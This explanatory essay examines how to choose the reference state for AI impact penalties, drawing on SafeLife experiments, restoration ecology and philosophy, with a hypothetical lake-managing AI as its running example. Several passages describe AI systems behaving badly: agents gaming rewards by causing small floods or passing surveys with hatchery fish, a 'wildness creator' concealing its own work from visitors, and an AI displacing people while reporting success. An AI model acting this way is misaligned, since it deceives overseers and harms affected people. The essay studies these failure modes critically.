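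Designers could replace "do nothing" with something safe, such as following the road, but they would then have to work out a safe default for every job. The appeal of an impact penalty was that it would spare them from listing what the AI should and shouldn't do. Lindner and colleagues consider this an open problem that designers have to solve before using such penalties for tasks that need continuous control.

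Chaotic worlds pose another difficulty because tiny differences grow into large ones. If an AI walks across a field, the weather a month later will differ in detail from what it would have been. Almost every action then seems to have an enormous effect when compared with any single history in which the AI did nothing. A penalty weight low enough to let the AI act may be too low to prevent serious damage, because the penalty doesn't distinguish a hurricane from an ordinary change in the weather.

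Lindner and colleagues say this matters most when the world is sensitive to ordinary actions, such as moving around. If it's sensitive only to unusual ones, such as firing a weapon, the penalty discourages only actions the AI rarely needs. Leaving fine detail out of the comparison helps somewhat, but chaos can also affect coarse features, such as whether it rains on a given day. They recommend comparing probabilities instead of single histories, as Armstrong and Levinstein did with their election story. As far as they knew in 2021, nobody had built a working penalty of this kind.

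### A livelier world

Researchers had already used a similar idea to score agents, though not to train them. In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) created test worlds from Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. An agent has to build patterns in some places or remove red ones in others, then find the exit. Green patterns stand in the way, and many collapse if the agent disturbs them, but the agent's reward doesn't depend on them. Some levels also contain "spawners", which produce yellow cells at random.

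Because of the spawners, there is no single idle world to compare with. Wainwright and Eckersley therefore run the world without the agent acting and record 1,000 successive states, starting from the moment the agent finished in its own run. They record another 1,000 states after the agent's run. For each square, they calculate how often it held each type of cell. If a square held a yellow cell in 300 of the 1,000 states in both runs, that counts as no deviation, even if the cell was never there at the same moments.

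They then calculate the earth mover's distance between the two sets of frequencies, which is the least shifting needed to turn one into the other. A pattern's disappearance therefore counts as a much larger change than a move of one square to the left.

Even this reference doesn't give an idle agent a perfect score. Two idle runs with spawners differ by chance by about 0.1 on a scale with a maximum of 1. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of recorded states, so reducing it to 0.01 would take about 100,000 states. An authority using such a reference at the lake would have to allow for this noise before accusing an AI of interfering.

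Wainwright and Eckersley also trained agents with a simple deployment-day penalty, which charged them for every cell that differed from its starting value. These are the average results for removing red patterns in levels with spawners:

| Penalty weight | Share of task completed | Damage to green patterns | Disturbance of yellow patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
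| 1.0 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

Without a penalty, the agents hardly affected the yellow patterns, since 0.09 is about what chance alone would produce. With a penalty weight of 0.5, they destroyed nearly all the new yellow growth, because each new cell counted as a difference from the starting state. The damage to the green patterns, which the penalty was supposed to prevent, fell only slightly. At a weight of 1.5, the agents did almost nothing. The destruction of new growth repeats the sushi result in a much larger world, although the effect was weaker in the levels where agents had to build patterns. There the yellow figure stayed near 0.1 until the weight reached 1.5, when it rose to 0.27.

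The step-by-step reference did better in these worlds. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) used it to penalise changes in an agent's ability to achieve one randomly generated goal. In levels with spawners where the task was to build, the agent with this penalty earned 111% of the reward of an agent with no penalty and caused 39% of its side effects. An agent with a deployment-day penalty usually earned nothing there. But in two of the three types of level without spawners, the deployment-day penalty prevented more side effects than the step-by-step one, though its agents earned less reward. This fits the earlier finding that a fixed reference works best where the AI is the only source of change.

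The gains from the step-by-step penalty were uneven, and in one type of level it removed only a quarter of the side effects. The researchers tested the agents on their training levels, and side effects tended to increase when the training covered more levels. Using more random goals had reduced side effects in the small grid worlds, but penalties with four or eight goals performed poorly in SafeLife, which surprised the researchers.

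The weight also remained a problem. When it was five times its usual final value, the agent became more cautious, and at higher values the agent stopped moving entirely. A later method in the same family, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), adjusts the weight while the agent runs.

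## What if the reference is nature before industry or before people?

The simulated worlds in these experiments had no past before the agent arrived, but a real lake has one. Many people who want an AI to leave nature alone want the lake as it was before the factories, or before anyone lived on its shores. By that standard, the lake is already far from its reference state when the AI starts work.

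### Three natural lakes

"A natural lake" can mean at least three things. George Peterken, an English woodland ecologist, distinguished several kinds of naturalness in a 1996 book about woods, and his terms apply to lakes too. An original-natural lake is the lake as it was before people had a significant ecological effect. A present-natural lake is the one that would exist today if they had never had one. A future-natural lake is the one that would eventually develop if everybody left now and stayed away.

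The original-natural lake existed, so its mud may hold evidence of it. The present-natural lake is a hypothetical one with today's climate and thousands of years of silt, but no dam and no foreign fish. The future-natural lake keeps many of the changes people made, because the foreign fish stay, the extinct ones don't come back, and the dam takes centuries to crumble.

Suppose the three lakes hold 100, 85 and 60 units of fish. As before, the AI leaves 45 units after ten years, and the stock would be 30 if it did nothing:

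| Reference | Stock in the reference | Deviation if the AI acts | Deviation if the AI does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original-natural | 100 | 55 | 70 |
| Present-natural | 85 | 40 | 55 |
| Future-natural | 60 | 15 | 30 |

A future-natural state could take centuries to develop, and the climate would change in the meantime. In 1956 the German botanist Reinhold Tüxen avoided this problem by making the artificial assumption that plants would reach their final state at once. His "potential natural vegetation" is what would grow on a site under that assumption if human influence ended, in today's climate and soil. Botanists have mapped it for whole countries.

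People easily mistake such a map for a record of the past. *Multiple baselines for restoration ecology* (Nogué, de Nascimento and colleagues, 2022) describes a restoration project on Gran Canaria whose planners believed that laurel forest had covered the site before people came. The potential vegetation map also showed laurel forest there. Fossil pollen from the site later showed that juniper and date palm had grown there until about 2,300 years ago, when fires became more common and grasses and shrubs spread. The map was a poor guide to the site's past vegetation, though it could still be right about what would grow there now.

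Global figures can cause the same confusion. Karl-Heinz Erb and colleagues estimated in 2018 that the world's plants hold about 450 billion tonnes of carbon, and that potential vegetation, the plants that would grow in today's climate if nobody used the land, would hold about 916 billion. *Circling the drain*, a paper on the extinction crisis, describes a similar halving of plant mass as a loss since farming began some 11,000 years ago. But ice sheets still covered much of Canada and Scandinavia then, so the plants of that time may have held less carbon than potential vegetation would hold now.

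### How much has nature lost, and since when?

Wild mammals on land and at sea weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, according to *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (Greenspoon and colleagues, 2025). The Weizmann Institute, where the study's lead author works, puts the figure today at about 60 million, a loss of 70%. Our World in Data puts the loss at roughly 85% over the last 100,000 years. By its figures, the total weight of wild land mammals had already fallen from about 120 million to 90 million tonnes by 10,000 years ago.

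The 1850s are an odd choice for a natural state because people and their livestock already weighed about as much as all wild mammals combined. But the evidence gets worse for earlier dates. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* criticizes journalists and campaigners for quoting one estimate of mammal mass before the great extinctions as if it were reliable, although the scientists who produced and reused it warned that it wasn't.

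Climate policy also uses a historical reference. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments agreed to try to limit warming to 1.5 °C above "pre-industrial levels", without giving a date. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change generally uses the average for 1850 to 1900, because earlier thermometer readings cover too little of the globe. Factories had been burning coal for decades by then. The panel estimates that the world warmed by about 0.1 °C between 1750 and that period, although the true figure could be zero. Counting from 1750 would therefore use up about a fifteenth of the 1.5 °C. The choice of period makes a modest difference for temperature, but it can make a far larger one for land.

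In *People have shaped most of terrestrial nature for at least 12,000 years*, Ellis, Gauthier and colleagues (2021) divided the world's land into about 1.4 million cells of 96 square kilometres. They used a reconstruction of past populations and land use to classify the cells at 60 dates. A cell counts as wild only if nobody lives, farms, grazes livestock or builds there. By this definition, 27.5% of the land was wild in 10,000 BCE and 19% in 2017. An older version of the same reconstruction had put the wild share at 82% as late as 6,000 BCE.

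To restore the wild share of that distant past, an AI would have to empty 63% of the world's land (about 86 million square kilometres) according to the older figures, or 8.5% (about 12 million) according to the newer ones. Most of the difference comes from a revision of the database that spread small populations over much more of the map.

The newer figure may overstate early human influence in some places and understate it in others. Ellis and colleagues infer that people shaped every inhabited cell, even one with a single family of foragers, which may exaggerate how much a few foragers changed. But the reconstruction leaves nearly half of North America empty in 10,000 BCE, which the researchers say conflicts with much of the evidence and probably reflects a bias against early land use.

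Even "before people" has no obvious date. *Landscape modification by Last Interglacial Neanderthals* concerns changes that another kind of human made more than 100,000 years ago. An owner who wants a lake without human influence has to decide whether to count Neanderthals as people.

### Several pasts at one site

Mud and peat build up in layers, and the pollen in each layer shows roughly which plants grew nearby at the time. Nogué and colleagues describe a site in the tropical Andes where researchers found five different states in this way. A nearby site supplied a sixth, from before people arrived:

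| Period | What was happening |
|---|---|
| About 42,000 years ago | No people yet |
| Before 1588 | Indigenous people occupied the land |
| 1588 to 1718 | Forest grew back after Europeans arrived |
| 1718 to 1819 | Mature forest, few people |
| After 1819 | New settlers cleared the forest |
| Today | Industrial agriculture |

An earlier reference date doesn't always mean a wilder landscape. The forest from before people arrived most resembled the forest of 1718 to 1819. An AI with a reference of 1800 would therefore aim for something close to untouched nature, but only because the population had collapsed after the European conquest. With a reference of 1550, the AI would aim for a landscape that people were using.

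Ecologists made a similar mistake about the Poor Knights Islands, off northern New Zealand. A tall forest of flowering trees covers the islands. Ecologists long took it to be their natural state and used it as a model for replanting damaged islands nearby. Then a soil core covering 2,000 years showed that Māori had cleared the original forest by fire in the 13th century and gardened the land for about 550 years. The present forest has grown up in the 180 years since they left. The original was mostly conifers, some of its tree species no longer grow there, and no island in northern New Zealand has anything like it now. If an AI had copied the Poor Knights forest across the region to restore nature before people, it would have spread the kind of forest that grows back on abandoned gardens.

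Even with a good record of the past, people still have to choose which period to use as the reference. *The normativity of ecological restoration reference models* (Prior and Smith, 2019) examines how a group of volunteers chose one for Carrifran, a 640-hectare valley in southern Scotland that sheep had grazed nearly bare. A peat bog in the valley holds pollen going back about 10,300 years. Hazel and birch came early, elm and oak arrived about 9,000 years ago, and alder arrived about 6,800 years ago. The group chose 6,000 years ago, when the woods were probably at their richest and farming was just about to begin. They wanted to plant every tree and shrub that grew there then, and nothing else.

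Small-leaved lime tested the rule. The peat contained a few grains of its pollen, but Peterken, who was advising the group, thought the tree had probably never been native so far north. He still suggested a few limes might be worth planting, and some members agreed, since lime could do well there as the climate warmed. The group's ecological planner objected that this would compromise the goal, and lime was taken off the list.

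Prior and Smith conclude that such references are "normative visions", descriptions of the landscape their makers want. They limit the claim to the two projects they studied, but it seems right about Carrifran. The pollen showed what had grown in the valley, and the group chose the richest moment because it valued variety and disliked the effects of farming. Someone who valued open hills could have used the same pollen to defend a later date.

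### Taking out the dams, then the town

The historical-nature reference fails the do-nothing test wherever people have changed a place, because an idle AI leaves their changes in place. An earlier reference also gives the AI more to do. Suppose the AI at the lake could remove the dams, end the fishing and close the town's water supply, and that the fish stock would then rise to 95 units. As in the earlier example, supplying water and power earns a task reward of 40 and leaves 45 units of fish.

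With the reference of 100 from before people, the AI scores 40 minus 55 times the penalty weight for supplying the town, and minus 5 times the weight for shutting off the supply. Shutting it off therefore scores higher at any weight above 0.8. With the reference of 80 from before industry, the weight has to exceed 2. With the deployment-day reference of 50, shutting off the supply never scores higher, because it leaves the stock at 95, which is much further from 50 than the 45 left by supplying the town.

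An owner who raises the weight to be safe would therefore push the AI towards closing the town. By Ellis and colleagues' figures, 51% of the world's land lies in map cells where farms, pastures and cities take up more than a fifth of the area. An AI that had to restore land to its state before farming would have to start there.

The artists Tega Brain, Julian Oliver and Bengt Sjölén satirized this idea in *Asunder* (2019), in which a simulated environmental manager proposes changes that would keep the planet within safe limits. According to Real Life's *Decision Trees*, the manager's proposals include moving Silicon Valley to the lithium mines of Chile and redesigning Dubai's whole coastline.

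The owner could forbid the AI to touch the town. That would help, but then the owner, rather than the reference, would decide case by case how much of the past to bring back. The AI might also have to keep working after it finished the restoration. Peterken warned the Carrifran group that nobody could recreate the past, because the soil and climate had changed since the date they chose. So the AI could end up restocking the lake indefinitely, as it could if the reference were a fixed count from deployment day.

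### Would it be the same nature?

Suppose the AI succeeds in putting every fish, reed and sandbank back where it was. The Australian philosopher Robert Elliot argued in 1982 that even a perfect restoration would lack part of the original's value. He was thinking of mining companies that promise to restore the land afterwards. He compared the restored land to a perfect forgery of a painting, which is worth less than the original even if nobody can tell them apart, because part of a painting's value lies in who made it and how. Elliot thought that part of nature's value comes from having arisen without people. A copy lacks that history, so the company can't give back what it destroyed.

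Elliot's argument is a problem for any reference that consists of measurements. An AI could dig up a marsh, build an identical one ten years later, and end with zero deviation from the reference. If Elliot is right, the AI has still done lasting damage that no survey of the new marsh could detect.

Eric Katz, an American philosopher, went further and objected to restoration even where no developer is looking for an excuse. As *Past Imperfect* (Alagona, Sandlos and Wiersma, 2012) summarises his view, restorers make imperfect human copies of ecosystems, and this technological fix strengthens the hold of human culture over formerly natural places. On this view, an AI that rebuilds the lake of 1700 and keeps it that way has made the lake a human project, just as the power company did.

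Andrew Light and Eric Higgs, who defend restoration, accept part of the criticism, agreeing that people should beware of "malicious" restorations that serve as a moral excuse for destructive developments. But they want restorers to bring back the conditions that let a place keep changing along a path like its earlier one, and they deny that restoration has to produce a copy. William Jordan compares the work to music or dance, in which the performance matters more than any finished object.

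Their reply answers Katz better than it answers Elliot. If an AI breaches an old dam and then leaves the river to recover on its own, it's hard to call that domination. If the AI adjusts the flow every hour to match a chart from 1700, Katz has a point. But neither approach restores the marsh's unbroken history. Elliot's argument is best understood as a reason not to wreck things in the first place. It has less force once the damage is done and the choice is between making a copy and leaving the site ruined.

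The Poor Knights forest is a difficult case for both critics. Its history includes fire and five centuries of gardening, but nobody designed what grew afterwards. Ecologists admired it as natural until they examined the soil, and publishing the results from the soil core presumably didn't reduce the forest's value.

### A machine to counter human influence

Keeping human influence out of a place takes a lot of human work, such as killing introduced animals, planting trees and filtering water. Harvard's Graduate School of Design describes this as a paradox of conservation that led the landscape architect Bradley Cantrell, the historian Laura Martin and the ecologist Erle Ellis to a thought experiment in 2017. They imagined handing the work to a machine, which they called a wildness creator.

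Inhabiting the Anthropocene's *Designing Autonomy*, a commentary on the wildness creator paper, quotes the paper's definition. The wildness creator is a deep-learning system (one that learns from data or experience through many layers of simple calculations) attached to equipment that can sense and change its surroundings. It sustains wildness by "enhancing nonhuman influences while countering all forms of human influence". People would build it, but it would learn for itself which methods work.

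*Automatic Wildness Creators?* (2020), a critical post by the technology writer Marco Fioretti on the blog Zona-M, gives the fullest account of how a wildness creator would operate. The system constantly looks for traces of people. It cancels noise, blocks artificial light, filters out industrial pollutants and removes visitors' litter. It also hides its own work, so that the place seems to visitors to run without any human influence. In time its methods become incomprehensible to people, and the plants and animals settle into patterns that no one has ever created or maintained.

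The wildness creator's reference is therefore a place with no human influence, whatever that place turns into. It measures deviation by the amount of human influence it detects. Because the reference isn't a past state, nobody has to choose a date. It still fails the do-nothing test, because an idle wildness creator lets the noise and pollution in.

The idea depends on not counting the machine as a human influence, even though people designed it, paid for it and decided where it would stand. Cantrell, Martin and Ellis treat it as a nonhuman actor because it would learn its own strategies. Someone who shares Katz's view could reply that a garden is still a garden when the gardener's methods surprise its owner. The hiding makes this worse, because it is meant to make visitors believe, falsely, that nobody is managing the valley.

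Animals and plants would also adapt to the machine. Suppose it waters any patch where seedlings wilt. Plants that wilt early would get more water and leave more offspring, and after enough generations they would fill the valley. A machine meant to prevent interference would then be strongly influencing evolution. Inhabiting the Anthropocene raises the general possibility that species could evolve ways to make the machine improve their surroundings.

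None of the three authors proposed building the wildness creator. "We make this proposition and immediately pull back," Cantrell told Ed Yong in *Artificial Intelligence*, an article that first appeared in The Atlantic. They wanted to show where conservation leads if its only aim is to take people out of nature. Martin thinks that goal is unachievable and that people should work out how to live alongside other species. Higgs told Yong that conservationists had learned from hard experience that they can protect nature only where people care about their land. Higgs said the wildness creator "is a denial of that".

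### Who tells the machine what counts as wild?

*Inhabiting the Anthropocene* points out that a wildness creator has no goal as clear as a driverless car's, which is to reach an address without hitting anything. If one species of fish starts to crowd out the others, whether the machine may kill some of them depends on its goal, which could be to protect rare species, keep common ones plentiful, preserve a particular mixture or provide clean water for a town.

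Victor Galaz and Mouazen made this criticism in a letter, *'New Wilderness' Requires Algorithmic Transparency* (2017). According to Inhabiting the Anthropocene, they argue that choosing among such goals always involves values. The design also can't meet the title's demand for transparency, because the machine hides its work and outgrows human understanding.

Ellis, Cantrell and Martin (2017) replied in their own letter, *Transparency and Control of Autonomous Wildness*. In their conversations with Yong, they did not dispute the premise. Martin said that conservationists present social and political decisions about which species may live in a place as purely technical. Ellis said that even well-meaning managers end up making everything conform to what their culture considers important. This was one reason machines interested him, since a system that learns its own rules might find ways of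 doing things that would never occur to people. His example of what to avoid was an Australian robot that kills crown-of-thorns starfish to protect coral, although the starfish is native to the reef.

Ellis's hope doesn't separate the machine's methods from its goal. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players of the board game Go, found moves that no human would have made, but it didn't decide what counts as winning. Real Life's essay compares conservation machines to AlphaGo and notes that nobody has agreed what a winning ecosystem looks like. A learning machine could free conservation from human habits about how to keep a lake wild, but someone would still have to decide which lakes count as wild. The essay warns that programmers could end up deciding which species live and die.

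*Power and accountability in reinforcement learning applications to environmental policy* (Chapman, Scoville and colleagues, 2022) shows how early these decisions come. Before a learning system can set a fishing quota, someone has to define the facts it can see, the actions it can take and the results that earn a reward. A system that sees only the number of fish of one species can't take account of the birds that eat them, and one that can only set quotas can't suggest closing a spawning ground in spring. A company that writes these definitions has power over the outcome even if a minister signs every decision. The paper adds that the company might be hard to hold to account afterwards, because a negligence claim usually requires showing that the harm was foreseeable, and a system like this is difficult to question.

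One of the wildness creator's inventors has since moved further from the idea of removing people. In *Cultivated Wildness*, Zhang and Cantrell (2023) want landscape architects to let ecosystems, animals and machines develop together into new kinds of wild place. They no longer ask machines to restore historical patterns or counter human influence. They cite the Florida Everglades as a place that is less wild than it looks, because monitoring stations supply data to computer models and operators control the water through thousands of miles of canals.

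Zhang and Cantrell also describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent on a simulation based on the storm drains of Norfolk, Virginia. The agent controlled the valves of two ponds and earned reward for preventing floods and keeping the ponds at a set level. After heavy rain, it repeatedly opened and closed the valves to release a little water at a time. This caused small floods downstream but kept the total volume below a threshold. Zhang and Cantrell see a new strategy that people hadn't considered. Someone whose cellar flooded might see an agent that had learned which floods barely reduced its reward. Both descriptions fit, and they differ in whether anyone wanted those floods.

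### Passing the test without bringing anything back

The thinner the record, the more freedom an owner has to choose a reference that suits them. Southern steelhead, trout that migrate to the sea and return to Californian streams to spawn, are an extreme case. Alagona and colleagues report that numbers in the best streams may have varied by up to five orders of magnitude from year to year, which could mean ten fish in a drought and a million in a wet year. A dam owner who had to restore "historical numbers" would cite the drought count, an opponent of the dam would cite the wet-year count, and both counts could be accurate.

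Where no counts exist, someone has to estimate the numbers. In the 1920s the naturalist Ernest Thompson Seton calculated that 65 million bison had lived in North America before Europeans came. He estimated bison density from travellers' reports and the density of livestock on the same plains, then multiplied it by the area where he believed bison had lived. He called the result a "safe estimate". Alagona and colleagues object that the reports were vague and often political, that nobody knows what cattle densities reveal about bison, and that the method leaves out Indigenous people's hunting.

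A reference that leaves out Indigenous people can include more wildlife than a place normally had. Some herds that explorers admired may have been unusually large because disease and war had killed the hunters. Scientists at the US National Park Service wrote in 1933 that managers should picture the animals of an area "before white men came", as if no one else had affected them. On the Pacific coast, *Archaeological and Contemporary Evidence Indicates Low Sea Otter Prevalence* proposes that people deliberately kept sea otters away from shellfish beds near their villages for thousands of years. An AI that treated that coast as uninhabited before Europeans came would fill it with otters and could ruin the shellfish that people had protected.

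The mistaken belief in untouched nature has distorted estimates, and Ellis and colleagues also connect it to failed policies of suppressing fires and to the removal of Indigenous peoples from their land. An AI that controlled the access roads and used land without people as its reference could also remove people from their land, while reporting that deviation from the reference was falling.

An owner can also satisfy a list of species without restoring the ecosystem. Suppose the authority requires the twelve kinds of fish that lived in the lake in 1700. The AI buys all twelve from a hatchery every spring, releases them the week before the survey and passes, although none of them ever breeds. The authority could require each kind to reproduce for several years without help, which would be harder to fake, but this test would still miss species that aren't on the list. Carrifran's list covers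 trees and shrubs, but wolves and wild cattle also lived in Scotland 6,000 years ago and would have affected where young trees could grow.

The owner may want control itself. An owner who wants to do as little as possible will look for a recent date or a bad year, but one who wants authority over the river, the roads and the neighbouring farms will prefer a remote date, because the lake of 10,000 years ago justifies almost any intervention and no living person can say that the AI has got it wrong. Elliot had a similar worry that restoration would give people a licence to manipulate nature, but here the owner doesn't need a mine or waste dump as a reason to intervene.

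### A guide without a fixed target

Most restorationists would say that history doesn't have to supply a target. Alagona and colleagues argue that a single past state makes a bad goal, because ecosystems have always changed and nobody can recreate the conditions that produced that state. But they also think conservation is impossible without history. History can show which fires a pine forest needs to regenerate, or what kind of stream salmon can use, without setting how many pines or salmon there should be.

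Restoration ecologists have a version of this called a dynamic reference. It describes several paths a place might follow, with different mixtures of species, rather than a single state. Prior and Smith quote the view that a project is satisfactory if the restored ecosystem falls anywhere within the combined range of these paths. At the lake, the authority might accept any stock between 60 and 100, provided the fish breed unaided and the water rises in spring and falls in autumn, as the mud shows it used to.

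Using a range as the reference removes the AI's reason to hold the lake at exactly 80 and lets the lake change with the climate. The reference still fails the do-nothing test, because an idle AI still leaves 30 units, but the AI at least has a point at which it can stop. A range is also easier to stretch than a single number, so an owner can make a poor lake acceptable by adding one more "possible path" to the reference. Real species losses may then be counted as permitted variation, much as they are overlooked when each generation of scientists accepts the smaller stocks it grew up with.

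Someone therefore has to decide what the range includes. On some of New Zealand's offshore islands, the people whose ancestors changed the land help decide. Nogué and colleagues describe researchers who combined pollen and charcoal records with Māori knowledge of the islands. The records show which forests Māori cleared for gardens. Māori communities there want some of that forest back, in forms that serve their cultural and economic needs as well as the islands' wildlife, and they don't all have to agree on a target year.

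## What if the reference is the natural course of events?

An owner who would rather not pick a date or a range can tell the AI to let nature take its course. Somebody then has to decide whether the lake's anglers are part of nature. If they are, the natural course is for the stock to fall to 30 units in ten years, as before. If they aren't, the natural course is what would happen without fishing, and the stock rises to perhaps 70 (an invented figure). An AI that leaves 45 units is therefore either 15 above the natural course or 25 below it. An idle AI, which leaves 30, meets the standard exactly if fishing is natural and misses it by 40 if it isn't.

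### Everything, or everything without people

In his 1874 essay *On Nature*, the English philosopher John Stuart Mill distinguished two main meanings of the word "nature". The first is everything that happens or could happen, together with its causes. The second is only what happens without human agency, or at least without "voluntary and intentional" human agency.

In the first sense, nobody can interfere with nature. Mill points out that a ship floats by the same laws as an uprooted tree, and that someone who swallows poison obeys the laws of nature as exactly as someone who eats dinner. Even an AI that drained the lake would have let nature take its course in this sense. In the second sense, every deliberate act interferes with nature, including digging, ploughing, building and wearing clothes. People who admire a bridge or a lightning rod are admiring a victory over nature.

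Mill was attacking the moral rule that people should follow nature. An owner may only want one machine to stay out of the way while people go on digging and ploughing. That isn't absurd, but another of Mill's arguments still applies. People naturally starve, freeze and drown, and every living creature dies, often painfully. If killing isn't right just because death is natural, nothing else is right just because it happens naturally. The owner therefore needs another reason to keep the AI out, such as distrust of its judgement.

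Mill's aside about intentional agency matters more for AI than it did for him, because most side effects are unintended. If only intended effects count as human, the algae that grow when fertiliser washes into the lake are natural, since nobody upstream intends them, but a programme to restock the fish is not. An owner who used this definition would exempt from the impact penalty most of the effects it was supposed to prevent.

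One reply is that naturalness comes in degrees. A lake with three rowing boats is more natural than a lake with a trawler, and the authority could rank outcomes by how natural they are. But to get a reference state from this ranking, it has to decide how natural is natural enough. If less human influence is always better, the AI can improve its score by removing the rowing boats. The authority could stop at three boats, but then it has a reason other than naturalness for wanting them there.

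Another reply is that the natural course is whatever nobody directs. If a thousand anglers each catch their supper, nobody plans the size of the stock that results. On this view a stock of 30 is natural, and so is 70 if the anglers lose interest, but 45 isn't if an AI keeps it there. This explains why someone who likes rewilding might object to a managed lake with plenty of fish. It also means that a free-for-all that empties the lake is natural, while the town's fishing quota is interference. An AI that draws water for the turbines, with no target for the fish, doesn't direct the stock either, so its effect on the fish would also count as natural.

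### The slave owner's offer

People who appeal to the natural course of events often mean what usually happens, or what ought to happen. The American philosopher Robert Nozick came across this difference in his essay "Coercion" (1969) while trying to distinguish threats from offers. Unlike an offer, a threat proposes to make someone worse off than a baseline. A robber who says "your money or your life" is making a threat, because people who keep their wallets don't normally get shot. A travel agent selling a holiday is making an offer, because people who don't pay for a holiday normally don't get one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nozick described this baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events".

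He then gave a case in which these words describe different courses of events. A slave owner beats a slave every morning for no reason. One day he promises to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does a certain job. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires, which is that nobody beats or owns anybody.

An AI can put a town in a similar position. Suppose the power company's AI has dried out the spawning beds every April to run the turbines, and the company now offers to leave the beds wet if the town buys more electricity. If the natural course is what usually happens, leaving the beds wet counts as a departure from it, because the AI usually dries them. Rare events also count as departures, so the AI would have a reason to hold back a once-in-a-century flood.

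If the natural course is what ought to happen, interference means leaving someone worse off than they should be. Suppose that much of the fishing is illegal and that the lake would hold 55 units if everyone obeyed the law. An AI that leaves 45 units in the lake is then 10 short, and one that does nothing is 25 short. Whenever other people are doing wrong, this reading gives the AI a reason to stop them, even though it was supposed to leave the lake alone.

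Nozick suggested that when the two baselines differ, people should use the one that the recipient of the proposal prefers. The slave would prefer the moral baseline, so the proposal he received is a threat. Maximilian Kiener, in *Coercion*, notes that critics objected to giving the recipient's preference this role. Michael Gorr thought that preferences should settle every case, but the Stanford Encyclopedia gives a counterexample: people would prefer free electricity, yet a company that cuts off customers who don't pay isn't coercing them. The preference rule can barely be applied to the lake, because the fish can't tell us which baseline they prefer, and the anglers and the birdwatchers want different ones.

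Alan Wertheimer compares the proposal with how well off the recipient ought to be, which often depends on the recipient's rights. This baseline gives the right answer about the slave. But an authority that adopted it would have to know what everyone around the lake is entitled to before it could measure interference, and designers wanted impact penalties partly to avoid having to list such entitlements. The baseline could also be circular, a complaint Kiener mentions about moral definitions of coercion. If "interfered" already means "did wrong", the authority can't explain why an action was wrong by saying that the AI interfered.

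David Zimmerman's proposal is more useful for AI. He imagines a destitute person on an island whose only prospective employer offers a pittance and also stops anyone from building boats. The pittance is better than nothing, but Zimmerman compares it with what the person could have had if the employer hadn't interfered. Similarly, the authority could leave the company's past conduct out of what it counts as normal, which would remove the April drying from the reference. This requires a record of what the company did and a forecast of how the lake would have fared otherwise, but not a complete theory of everybody's rights.

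### What a lake is for

"Natural" can also refer to what a thing is for, or what someone made it for. Aristotle held that natural things contain a source of change and develop towards an end, as an acorn grows into an oak. He repeats the remark that if a buried wooden bed sprouted, it would produce wood, not another bed. The medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, called whatever goes against a thing's inclination "violent" and thought that nothing could be both violent and natural.

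On this reading, interfering with a thing means preventing it from becoming or doing what it is meant to. Caging a migratory bird interferes with it, even if people have caged such birds for centuries, but watering a wilting oak doesn't. This is an advantage over a penalty on differences, which doesn't distinguish help from hindrance. The reading also gives the AI many reasons to intervene, such as when a dam keeps a salmon from reaching the place where it spawns.

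Darwin's theory removes much of the support for this view. Natural selection explains why eyes are good at seeing without a designer. Some philosophers of biology still say that a heart is "for" pumping blood, because animals whose hearts pumped well left more offspring. But on this account, only products of selection have purposes. Lakes don't have offspring, so nothing has selected a lake for holding 70 fish instead of 30. Purposes within the lake also conflict. A fish's gills are for breathing and a parasite's hooks are for holding on to the gills, and an AI can't serve both purposes.

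A religious believer can accept all this and reply that God works through natural causes, including selection. Darwin would then have explained how the fish came about, and left open whether anyone intended them. This reply is consistent, but an AI can't work out from it which stock of fish God intended. Mill complained that people treat some parts of nature as signs of the Creator's will, "selected according to the speaker's predilections". He also argued that if a just and benevolent God alone made the world, it must be a "designedly imperfect work" for people to improve. Someone who agreed might want the AI to drain a malarial marsh and think it wrong to leave the marsh alone. Other religious teaching favours restraint, such as the rule in Leviticus that farmers leave their fields fallow every seventh year. An owner who wants nature as God intended it therefore has to take the instructions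 from a religious tradition, because the AI can't get them by studying the lake.

### Starting, unblocking and stopping

Everyday morality draws the line in another way, by the part someone played in a harm. The English philosopher Philippa Foot began the modern debate about it in 1967. According to Fiona Woollard's survey, *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, Foot saw each harm as the result of a sequence of events. Someone who starts the sequence, or keeps it going when it would have stopped, does harm. Someone who fails to stop it only allows harm, and Foot thought the same of someone who removes an obstacle that was holding it back. Most people who accept the distinction think doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it.

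*Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid* (McMahan, 1993) argues that removing an obstacle to harm can count as either doing harm or allowing it. Suppose a firefighter puts up a net to catch someone who has jumped from a burning building. If the jumper's enemy takes the net away, the enemy does harm, but if the firefighter moves it to catch two other people, the firefighter only allows harm. McMahan concludes that taking away protection counts as killing if the protection was already working, complete and self-sustaining. Withdrawing aid counts as letting die if the aid was still in progress and needed more from the person giving it.

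Woollard puts more weight on who owns the barrier. A man who moves his own net to save his wife allows the jumper to die, but if he takes the jumper's net for the same purpose, he does harm. The distinctions can be applied to the lake roughly like this:

| What the AI does | Its part in the harm | Doing or allowing |
|---|---|---|
| Pumps poison into the lake | Starts the sequence | Doing |
| Opens a gate that the town built to keep poison out | Removes someone else's barrier | Doing |
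| Knocks down a finished embankment that it built for the town | Removes complete, self-sustaining protection | Doing |
| Stops supplying oxygen from its own pumps | Withdraws its own continuing aid | Allowing |
| Ignores a stranger's spill | Fails to prevent the harm | Allowing |

The embankment resembles the vase in the conveyor-belt experiments. Once an agent had lifted the vase off the belt, the rescue was complete. The never-deployed reference rewarded the agent for putting the vase back, but the distinction between doing and allowing counts that as doing harm, which is the answer people wanted.

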